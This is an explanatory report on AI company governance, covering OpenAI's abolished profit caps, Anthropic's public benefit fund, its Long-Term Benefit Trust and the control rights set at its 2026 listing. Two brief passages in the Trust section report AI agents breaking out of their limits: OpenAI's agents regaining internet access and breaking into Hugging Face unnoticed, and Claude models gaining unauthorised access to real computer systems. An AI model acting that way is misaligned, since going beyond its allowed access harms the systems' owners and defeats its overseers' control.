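In 2019 OpenAI capped its first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap after returning $1 billion. If that investment earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. If it earned $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

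The 100x cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor in advance and expected the multiples to fall as its prospects became clearer. Microsoft was not in the first round, according to Fortune (2019). In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently referring to new investors, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Employees also had caps, but the post does not establish how these worked.

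The post also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, each ceiling would be about 6.2 times as high after ten years. The investor with $10 million in the earlier example could then receive $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion. A 10% chance of $6.2 billion is worth $620 million, slightly more than the $600 million from the careful route, so the investor would again prefer to rush.

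A ceiling that rises this fast hardly limits an investor who has reached it, because the stake can keep earning 20% a year. The change would therefore have kept the cap but removed much of its effect.

The reports are plausible but unconfirmed. According to the post, OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged the change, and Not For Private Gain found in November 2025 that the company had still not disclosed the details of its caps. Even if the reports are true, at most one annual increase could have taken effect before OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025. It would have raised a $1 billion cap to $1.2 billion.

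### What replaced the cap

OpenAI's restructuring plan of December 2024 did not mention the caps. In May 2025, the company promised to keep the nonprofit in control and, in the same announcement, made clear that it would remove the caps. When the restructuring closed, investors received ordinary shares with no ceiling on returns. The OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the company and a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold.

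According to a column published by Advisor Perspectives (2025), early investors such as Khosla Ventures, Infosys and Peter Thiel had the most to gain from the change, while SoftBank was unlikely to make 100 times its money. SoftBank had agreed to invest $30 billion at a much higher valuation, and 100 times that investment would have been $3 trillion. Its cap may have been much lower, however, since OpenAI had stopped offering the 100-times cap years before.

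OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers, but the foundation's tax filing suggests a minimum. At the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in further shares, according to the New York Times report quoted by Slashdot. Those rights are presumably the warrant. If $140.2 billion was 26% of the company, the company was worth about $539 billion. A right to receive shares only in certain circumstances cannot be worth more than the shares themselves, so the warrant must cover at least about 5% of the company if the filing values it correctly. It may cover much more, because a tenfold rise is far from certain.

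### Which arrangement gives the nonprofit more?

The answer depends on how much OpenAI pays its owners and on the sum of the old ceilings, which is unknown. Suppose the ceilings for investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have received 2% of all payouts until investors and employees had received that much, and all payouts after that. The 2% matches its reported stake in 2023. Under the new arrangement, it receives 26% of all payouts, however large the total. The table leaves out the warrant, the effect of later share sales and when the money arrives.

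| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion (moderate success) | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion (ranking flips) | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion (extreme success) | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The ranking flips when the total paid out is about 1.35 times the sum of the ceilings, which means 26% of the total is above the ceilings. It would flip at about $680 billion if the ceilings added up to $500 billion, and at about $4.1 trillion if they added up to $3 trillion. If the assumed $1 trillion sum rose 20% a year for ten years, the flip would come at $8.4 trillion.

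The warrant does little to close the gap at the highest valuations. In the $10 trillion case, an extra 5% of the company would be worth $500 billion, but the warrant would have to raise the foundation's stake to 90% to match what the foundation would have received under the old caps.

In effect, the nonprofit gave up most of the money it would have received if OpenAI became the most profitable business in history, in return for a much larger share of any lesser success. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argues that this was a terrible bargain because the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion. He could be right even if a moderate success was the most likely outcome, because a small chance of receiving trillions is worth a lot. But that depends on how low the ceilings were and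 how likely the extreme outcome is, which outsiders don't know.

One argument for taking the shares is that the foundation's large stake lets it start spending sooner, which Not For Private Gain accepts even though it has criticised the loss of the caps. A charity that wants to prevent harm from AI can do more with money before the most powerful systems arrive than with a claim on profits afterwards.

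On the other hand, the public might need the money most after an extreme success. If one company earned $10 trillion by replacing human labour, many people could lose their incomes while its owners became enormously rich. The caps would have sent most of the gains to a charity in that case. But this protection was weaker in practice than the table suggests, because investors who expected to reach their caps had a strong incentive to press for their removal beforehand.

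### Could a better cap have worked?

Critics in 2019 thought the cap was too high to matter. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared a hundredfold return to the gains from investing early in a very successful start-up. On that view, the cap would not reduce the return on even a spectacular investment.

This objection looks weaker now. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, anyone who invested when the company was worth less than $8.5 billion would have made more than 100 times their money, ignoring dilution from later share sales. A cap can also influence investors long before they reach it because, as in the earlier example, an investor choosing between a careful plan and a reckless one cares about the possible return, even if it is years away.

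A low cap, on the other hand, may lead investors to put their money elsewhere. Investors reportedly demanded that OpenAI remove its caps, which suggests that the caps contributed to its difficulty in raising money before the restructuring. That difficulty can't be attributed to the caps alone, because the restructuring also reduced the nonprofit's control over the business.

Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, two years after Altman described the cap as being in single digits. If Microsoft's cap was in that range, investors were willing to accept a fairly tight limit when OpenAI needed billions of dollars and they had few comparable companies to choose from. Persuading them to accept one became harder once OpenAI needed hundreds of billions and rivals such as Anthropic offered unlimited returns.

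A cap set as a multiple of the investment also becomes looser in dollars as a company grows. Even with a cap of five times rather than 100, investors who bought shares at a valuation of $852 billion would reach it only when the company was worth about $4.3 trillion, again ignoring dilution. They could receive $610 billion on a $122 billion funding round before the nonprofit got anything from their stakes. To keep the public's claim from shrinking, OpenAI would have needed to cap total payouts as well. Each new group of investors would then have had to share whatever remained under that limit, which would have made the shares even harder to sell.

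### Giving money away without a cap

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, would place the obligation on the company instead of on each investor. An AI developer would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large compared with the world economy.

Suppose a company promised 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output, or very roughly $1 trillion. It would owe nothing in a year when it earned $50 billion, and $400 billion in a year when it earned $3 trillion. The promise should deter few investors, since most of them don't expect profits that large. But investors would still keep 80% of the profit above the threshold, so the clause would do much more to share the gains than to discourage the company from taking big risks to earn them.

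Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. According to its *Form S-1*, Class A and Class N shareholders have identical rights except for voting and conversion. In October 2026, shortly before its listing, the company instead committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and mentions workers whose jobs AI disrupts as one possible focus. At the listing price of $83, the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion.

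The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. The choice also leaves control with Anthropic. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the listing document, under which Anthropic's board decides how to distribute the fund's assets until the board approves a governance structure. The fund may donate, transfer or sell its shares. Anthropic has promised not to use them for lobbying or political giving and to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

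OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, so attorneys general can go to court if it misuses its shares. Nothing Anthropic has published gives the public a similar claim on the fund. Until the fund gives its shares away, they belong to a company whose directors must weigh the public benefit against shareholders' returns.

Anthropic's board may add up to 2% of the company to the fund, or nothing, each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the listing price. The first milestone is $124.50. To prevent a brief jump from counting, the shares must have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and averaged above it over the last ten. A tenfold rise in the share price would pass five milestones and a hundredfold rise would pass eleven, which would let the fund grow to roughly 15% and 27% of the company. OpenAI's original cap, by contrast,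 gave the nonprofit everything a first-round investor's stake earned beyond a hundredfold return.

The company's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic's listing document describes these pledges as expressions of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. If they all keep their pledges, they will still have about $28 billion between them at that price.

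About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, and the company adds up to three shares for each one pledged. Anthropic expects the fund, the pledges and the matching gifts to total roughly 20% of its shares. That is not far below the OpenAI Foundation's stake, but the foundation already owns its shares, while much of Anthropic's total depends on the founders not changing their minds.

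None of this reduces what Anthropic's investors can earn, and the gifts are worth more when the share price is higher. Canelakes calculated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matches were worth about $144 billion on 23 November, down from an estimated $156 billion four days earlier because the share price had fallen. Charities that expect to receive this money now have the same interest in Anthropic's share price as its investors.

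## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work, and what has it done?

Anthropic does not cap its investors' returns, so its mission lock depends mainly on who chooses the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect four of the seven directors. By October 2026 it had appointed four directors, one of whom had since resigned, and there was no public case of it opposing management. In most circumstances it could stop a model only through the board.

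### How the Trust works

Anthropic's founders planned an arrangement like this early on. Documents for a 2021 funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect its first director until 2023. Anthropic used that time to redesign the committee as a trust, then amended its certificate of incorporation to create the Class T stock. It also gave investors in the 2023 and later funding rounds a board seat.

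The Trust's power over the board grew in stages. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic phased in this power so that it could correct mistakes in an experimental design. It also thought that a young company worked best with few people to consult, and that checks would matter more as its effects on society grew. The board now has seven seats.

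The Trust is supposed to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. The trustees now elect their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Short terms let them quickly replace a colleague who does the job badly or causes trouble. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

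Trustees receive no shares but do receive a salary, which *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) puts at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Fixed pay gives trustees no reason to want faster growth, but they could lose it if their fellow trustees do not re-elect them. Weinberg and Pau's source also said that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

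The company must warn the Trust before certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees cannot forbid such a step themselves, but the warning gives them time to act through their directors.

### Why the founders gave the Trust directors to elect

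When Anthropic announced the Trust, it explained why it wanted to change the board but did not discuss a veto. It argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does to them, while the general public cannot. Directors who answer only to shareholders have little reason to prevent harm to the public. Anthropic therefore left the important decisions with its directors and made most of them answerable to the trustees as well.

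Choosing directors can influence a company much earlier than a veto can. A board hires the chief executive and can tie executives' pay to careful testing long before a model is finished, while someone who holds only a veto may first use it when customers are already waiting. Most trustees have had demanding jobs elsewhere, and they can choose a good director without being able to judge a technical safety report.

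The disadvantage is that the trustees depend on their directors to act. During OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not. One of his reasons, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, was that directors chosen by the Trust still have legal duties to shareholders. TIME concluded that in practice these directors would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board.

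Israel's argument is legally weaker than it sounds, because an ordinary company's board can also dismiss its chief executive overnight, and courts rarely interfere. But he may well be right about how cautious the Trust's directors would be. If so, they would also hesitate to hold back a profitable model, and the feature that reassured investors in 2023 would make the Trust less useful in an emergency.

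### Can the Trust stop a model directly?

The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, described its role as appointing directors who will balance the company's commitments to shareholders and to its public benefit (Anthropic, April 2026). The Trust does not manage Anthropic or set its commercial strategy.

Reports differ on whether the Trust can also block decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that it could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Weinberg and Pau had written in August that its one major formal power was to elect most of the board. Their account fits better with the listing document that Anthropic filed four days after the Bilanz article. The document states that the Class T share "generally" lets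 the Trust elect and remove most directors, but gives it no vote on other matters put to shareholders as a whole.

The Trust has a say over some models under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its AI. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But the board and the Trust must both approve the company's Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems pose anyway (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

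This gives the trustees something close to a veto when competition is most likely to lower the company's standards. Its value depends on who decides whether the argument carries enough weight to need their approval. Sharma also advises investors to ask how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust. The requirement is in a company policy, which is usually much easier to change than a certificate of incorporation.

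### How long would the indirect route take?

In other cases, trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to work through the board. The fastest way would be to persuade the four directors they had appointed. If all four agreed, they could outvote the other three at an emergency meeting, perhaps within a day or two. The trustees could also threaten to replace anyone who refused.

If persuasion failed, the trustees would need new directors. Delaware law generally lets shareholders act by written consent instead of at a meeting, unless the certificate of incorporation forbids it. The trustees could therefore probably replace directors as soon as they had suitable candidates, although the certificate for the November listing requires additional approval for one of their seats.

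These are rough estimates of how long each step might take:

| Step | Trustees are well prepared | Trustees are unprepared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn of the danger and agree to act | 1 to 2 days | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Find new directors and replace the old ones | 1 day | 2 to 5 months |
| New board studies the evidence and votes | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Chief executive complies or the board replaces him | 1 day | 1 to 4 weeks |
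| Total | 4 to 7 days | About 3 to 7 months |

How quickly the Trust can fill board seats depends mostly on how long it takes to find directors. It left one of its seats empty for about five months in 2026. It would presumably move faster in an emergency, especially if the trustees had already agreed on people willing to step in.

Even a week would be too long in some cases. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face within six days, and the company did not notice. The indirect route suits a dispute over a planned release better, because the trustees might have several weeks' warning.

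### The directors it has chosen

The Trust had appointed four directors by October 2026:

| Director | Background | Appointed | Position in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | By January 2026 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official under Donald Trump | February 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |
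| Vas Narasimhan | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |

Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but loops worked out that it must have been the Trust, because other shareholders had elected the remaining directors.

The Trust was slow to use its right to elect a majority of the board. TIME reported in May 2024 that the Trust would be able to elect three of the five directors that November. Its appointees became a majority only when Narasimhan joined, about 17 months after that November. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the arrival to 14 April 2026. The board had grown to seven seats by then.

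The Trust's majority ended in May when Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. Its directors had outnumbered the others for less than seven weeks since 2023. The Trust had not replaced Kreps by 7 October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Management gained this advantage without having to weaken the Trust, because the trustees had left the seat empty.

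None of the four directors made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and its choices of directors support that view. But experience outside AI can be useful. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, in an industry where products have to pass safety trials before they are sold.

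Narasimhan and Liddell were also the only two members of the board's safety and risk committee in late October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Sharma says this committee helps oversee the safety and security of Anthropic's models. People the Trust chose are therefore well placed to hear about a dangerous model before its release, if staff tell them.

### How the trustees have changed

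Only Shah remains of the original five trustees. The others were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation research institute; Kanika Bahl, who runs the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano resigned before taking a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and his seat was still empty in late May. He now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

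In January 2026, Bahl and Robinson left and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined. Shah said the Trust needed people who understood AI's growing role in competition between countries (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October (Kahn, 2026). The fourth trustee at that point was Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank Center for a New American Security, and one seat was empty.

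The trustees' backgrounds have shifted from AI safety research and charity work towards government, economics and science. Anthropic's listing document still includes AI safety among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, but none of the four trustees in October had specialised in it. They may be better than their predecessors at choosing directors for an enormous company whose products affect jobs and national security, but without expert help they are probably worse at noticing when a technical report has missed a danger.

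Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But the rule that trustees may have no financial stake matters less if they can expect to join the company afterwards, particularly since management would decide whether to hire them.

His departure also left two of the five seats empty while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Stubbs filled only one of them. A smaller Trust can still elect directors, but it has fewer people to share the work and less variety of opinion. In September and early October, both the Trust and its group of directors were short of members while the company was rewriting the rules about who would control it.

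### Unneeded or untested?

There is no public record of the Trust removing a director, refusing to approve a Risk Report or appointing someone against management's wishes. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, publicly welcomed Cuéllar, Narasimhan and Stubbs. Bahl and Robinson praised the company's leaders when they left.

This record is consistent with the Trust working well. Trustees who attend board meetings can raise concerns before anyone has committed to a plan, and managers may drop ideas they expect the trustees to dislike. Shareholders in ordinary companies also influence directors mostly without removing them. Anthropic's leaders set up the Trust and chose its first trustees, so the leaders and trustees may simply have agreed about most decisions so far.

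This record is also consistent with a Trust that could not win a serious dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The Trust has since gained the right to elect most of the board, which answers part of that criticism. But the directors it has appointed are experienced executives and officials whom investors had little reason to oppose. Cornell professor Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

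The trustees might have pressed for changes on at least one occasion. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later announced changes to its safety and security work and planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The public does not know whether the trustees asked for any of this or whether management would have done the same without them.

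Outsiders know more about OpenAI's overseers than about Anthropic's Trust, partly because Musk's lawsuit forced OpenAI's overseers to testify. Zico Kolter said under oath that his committee had formally requested two delays. Nobody has given comparable testimony about the Trust, which may have been just as active in private.

So far, the Trust appears untested in a conflict with management. Private advice may have prevented one, but the Trust would have had difficulty winning, since its directors held a board majority for only a few weeks. Anthropic could provide better evidence by disclosing how often the trustees have advised against a plan and what the company did next.

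## What changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public?

When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, outside investors lost the one board seat they had filled, and the seven co-founders gained a majority of ordinary shareholder votes. The Trust kept the right to choose four of the seven directors, but the board's nominating committee and the employees can now stop it from replacing one of those four. The new rules protect the mission well against impatient investors but much less against the founders.

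### What the new shareholders bought

Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The company also sold $26 billion of Class N shares at the same price to seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after costs, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

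Class N shares earn the same returns as Class A shares but generally have no vote. They usually turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A chip supplier with Class N shares can therefore profit from Anthropic's growth and sell its stake at full price, but it cannot vote against the board in the meantime.

On general matters, public shareholders can vote but cannot outvote the single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the votes. All the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. Popular AI (2026) explained in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that selling more Class A shares does not change this split. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

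A company owned by the co-founders holds the Class F share. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and their combined holdings make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Those shares give them at least another 5% or so of general votes, so they control about 55% of those votes when they agree.

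Giving shares away would barely weaken the co-founders' control. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder can donate 98% of their holding and still keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven gave away the 80% they have pledged, they would own about 2% of the company and still decide most shareholder votes.

### Who fills the seven seats?

Before the listing, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of preferred shares, which carry extra rights and which start-ups often sell to their backers, elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The Trust filled the other four seats, as loops described in October. The vote attached to the Class F share now decides the election of all three directors the Trust does not choose.

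| Seats | Directors in late October 2026 | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | Founders, through Class F |
| One | Yasmin Razavi | Preferred investors | Founders, through Class F |
| Four | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The Trust | The Trust, with a check on one seat |

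Razavi did not have to leave, but the founders can now replace her. Investors also lost a power tied to her seat. According to loops, if she withheld approval from certain new share issues, such as an employee option plan, rules protecting investors from dilution took effect.

### The designated director

The Trust can fill three of its four board seats without anyone's approval. The fourth is for a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for this seat and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove the designated director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct.

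The employees presumably vote through their Class E shares, which the co-founders do not hold.

The Trust and the founders can each count on filling three seats, so the designated director has the deciding vote when the two groups disagree. Suppose the trustees and the three directors the Trust controls outright want to delay a dangerous model, but the three directors elected by the founders want to release it. If the designated director supports a delay, the board votes four to three to wait.

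If the seat is empty, the board splits three to three. The trustees can propose a new director who favours delay, but the committee can refuse and call an employee vote. Before the listing, the chief executive could usually break a tie. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei would decide whether to release the model.

The trustees are worse off if the designated director sides with the founders. The board then votes four to three for release, although the Trust chose most of the directors. Disagreeing about a release is not misconduct, so the committee could refuse to let the trustees remove the director. If the employees supported the committee, the director would stay and the founders' side would keep its majority. Waiting out the director's term might not help, because under Delaware law directors normally remain in office until someone succeeds them, and the committee could challenge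 the successor too.

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This is fair when they block a removal, which could leave the trustees facing a hostile majority they had appointed themselves. But it is too strong when they block an appointment, because the committee and the employees can reject the Trust's candidate but, according to 凤凰网, cannot install their own. The founders would still lack a fourth director.

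This new check weakens the Trust. In the certificate of incorporation in force in early October, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the Trust's choice of directors. Trustees with a candidate ready could probably have replaced any of their four directors within a day. They can still replace three that quickly, but a contested change to the fourth now requires an employee vote, which could easily take longer than the few days before a planned release.

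The nominating committee's membership makes the check more useful to management. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have independent directors on this committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", one where a single holder or group can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, KSL reported. Amodei, who is the company's president and chairs the board, can therefore help decide whether to challenge the Trust.

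Boards usually appoint their own committees, so four Trust directors voting together might be able to change this one before a dispute began. They could not change it while one of their seats was empty, as it was in late October, because they would have only three of six votes.

There is a reasonable case for some check of this kind. Jesse Fried, whose work with Reiter warned about both reckless and timid guardians, told Fortune that the independent directors guarding the social mission of Ben & Jerry's could do almost anything to its owner, Unilever, and were hard to remove. Trustees can make bad appointments too. The power to challenge one director out of seven restrains them only mildly in ordinary times, but that director's vote matters most in the disputes for which Anthropic created the Trust.

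### Would employees support the Trust?

Employees vote only when the committee refuses one of the Trust's decisions. They cannot start a vote themselves, even if they think the designated director has become too close to management. The committee decides when to consult them, and presumably would not if it expected the Trust to win.

OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that management would often win. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and 凤凰网 observes that Anthropic appears to have turned that kind of employee power into a formal rule. Anthropic's employees work for the founders every day, while few of them are likely to have met the trustees.

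The employees' shares could influence their votes too. Since 19 November they have been able to check the market value of their shares every day, and Anthropic closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Most would expect a long delay to an important model to lower that price, and they would be voting on the director whose vote could cause the delay. Even employees who have promised their shares to charity have some reason to care, because the charity would receive less if the price fell.

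But some employees would be better judges of the dispute than anyone on the board. They train and test the models, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission. If the safety researchers who found a danger told their colleagues, the vote could go against management. A vote is also less destructive than the threat of mass resignation that OpenAI's directors faced. Employees could side with the Trust without quitting, and those who disagreed with the result would have less reason to think they had to quit to be heard.

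Much would depend on what employees knew before they voted. The trustees would have to explain, possibly within days, why they wanted a different director. They might not be free to describe the test results behind their decision, while the founders could speak to the whole company at any time. OpenAI's board lost its staff's support partly because it gave them no examples of what Altman had done, and Anthropic's trustees could easily have the same problem.

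An employee vote would at least be hard to hide, because US securities rules require listed companies to announce changes of directors promptly and to publish the results of shareholder votes. If employees vote as holders of Class E shares, the public would probably learn that the Trust and the committee had disagreed and which side had won. But it would not learn about any candidate the trustees dropped because they expected the committee to object.

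### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders vote the Class F share as a group, and a majority of those who remain members of their company decides how. If all seven remain, any four can cast the full 50.1%. The other three can't cast any part of it separately, but they can still vote their own Class A shares as they wish.

If no majority agrees, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes in proportion. Suppose three founders support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 70% to 30% in favour. The Class F votes also split 70 to 30, and the proposal passes with 70% of the total. Public shareholders would decide the result, although they own none of the Class F share.

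This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences privately. It also gives investors real influence only when the founders are divided, which may be when the company is least stable. Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, so a deadlock would require an abstention, more than two options or an even number of remaining founders.

As founders leave, control passes to fewer people, because a majority falls from four votes out of seven to three out of five and then two out of three. If the Amodeis and one other founder were the last members, the two siblings could, whenever they agreed, cast 50.1% of general shareholder votes and choose three of the company's seven directors. The arrangement ends automatically once fewer than three of the original founders have been at the company for 90 days in a row.

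The founders' control has no fixed end date. According to 凤凰网, they gain an option to give it up in November 2036, ten years after the listing, but they don't have to use it. All seven could in principle keep control for decades. By then they might have different views about safety or might no longer do technical work, and shareholders would have no way to vote them out.

Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, KSL reported. The Trust will still choose four directors, so ordinary shareholders will elect only three, or about one a year. Staggered boards like this were once a common defence against hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly abandoned them this century because they make directors less responsive to shareholders.

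The Class T share does not expire with the founders' share. A bidder who bought most of the Class A shares after the founders left could win at most the three seats outside the Trust's control, and would probably need up to three years to win all three. Staggered terms add fairly little protection while the Trust chooses the majority of directors, but they would matter much more if the Trust were also gone.

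Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic "indefinitely" and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left. On that view, the Trust is weakest now, while the founders hold the top jobs and elect three directors, and will later become the most powerful body in the company. The trustees at that point may never have worked with the people who designed the Trust.

KSL instead ranks the founders' company second to the Trust in board elections. Both descriptions are accurate, because the Trust fills more seats while the founders run the business, decide general shareholder votes and can challenge the Trust's fourth director.

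### Investors have fewer votes but still have money

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026. By August, they had begun preparing the new share class to shield themselves from outside shareholders, according to Weinberg and Pau. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* then reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the plan. Investors who gave up influence gained a listing that let them sell shares that had been hard to trade.

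The company argues that someone has to protect the mission from the market, and that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as KSL quotes the filing. Listed companies publish results every quarter, and shareholders can press directors to cut spending that does not soon pay off, with safety research an obvious target. Popular AI raises concerns about how much power the founders have, but accepts that their control could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns.

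This part of the structure should protect the company from activist investors and unwanted takeovers. An activist fund could buy billions of dollars of Class A shares and still be unable to elect a single director while the founders are united. A buyer could not take over the company just by offering shareholders a high price, as Elon Musk did with Twitter, because a merger normally needs a shareholder vote and the founders could defeat it on their own. Public benefit corporation status lets directors turn down such an offer, and the Class F share makes it much harder for shareholders to punish them for doing so.

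But investors can still refuse to provide more money. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before the listing and commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. The listing added $117 billion, for a total of about $248 billion, less than a third of those commitments. Anthropic will pay over several years and can use its revenue, so it is not short of money today. But if it needs to sell more shares, it will raise less from each one if the price has fallen, and directors will know this when they consider delaying a product.

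Broadcom and Google cannot vote in board elections with their Class N shares, but they have influence because Anthropic needs their chips and computers. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help it pay the rent, Zinner reported, and it bought about $1 billion of shares on 20 November. Google's purchase of about $10 billion in shares reduced the further financing that Anthropic could request from it, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Both companies now have two reasons to want Anthropic to grow, because growth increases their sales and the value of their shares.

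### Founders answer to fewer people

Anthropic's chief executive and president belong to the group that elects three members of the board meant to supervise them, and they hold two of those three seats themselves. OpenAI's structure gives its executives no comparable power because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, although Altman also sits on the foundation's board.

The founders also have a financial interest, since each one's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price. The trustees, who cannot own stock, share control of the board with these seven people, who stand to gain or lose billions from its decisions. Even if the founders keep their pledges, each would still own about $4 billion of shares at that price.

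Anthropic can reply that these same people created the Trust, gave it the power to choose most of the board and pledged to give away most of their wealth. Those choices are good evidence of what they wanted at the time, but weaker evidence of what they will want under pressure. A mission lock is meant to protect the mission if a company's leaders change their minds.

Sincere leaders can be a problem too. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley work in "echo chambers" where they sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. Founders who think their company is the safest developer might conclude that almost any step that keeps it ahead serves the mission. Investors could not correct that mistake, and Popular AI points out that buying shares or paying for Claude gives outsiders no real say over the founders' judgement.

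Shareholders generally dislike public benefit corporations because the form gives the board more power than shareholders, the Associated Press article noted. Large investors have long opposed shares with unequal votes, though they often buy them anyway. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years of trading, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points.

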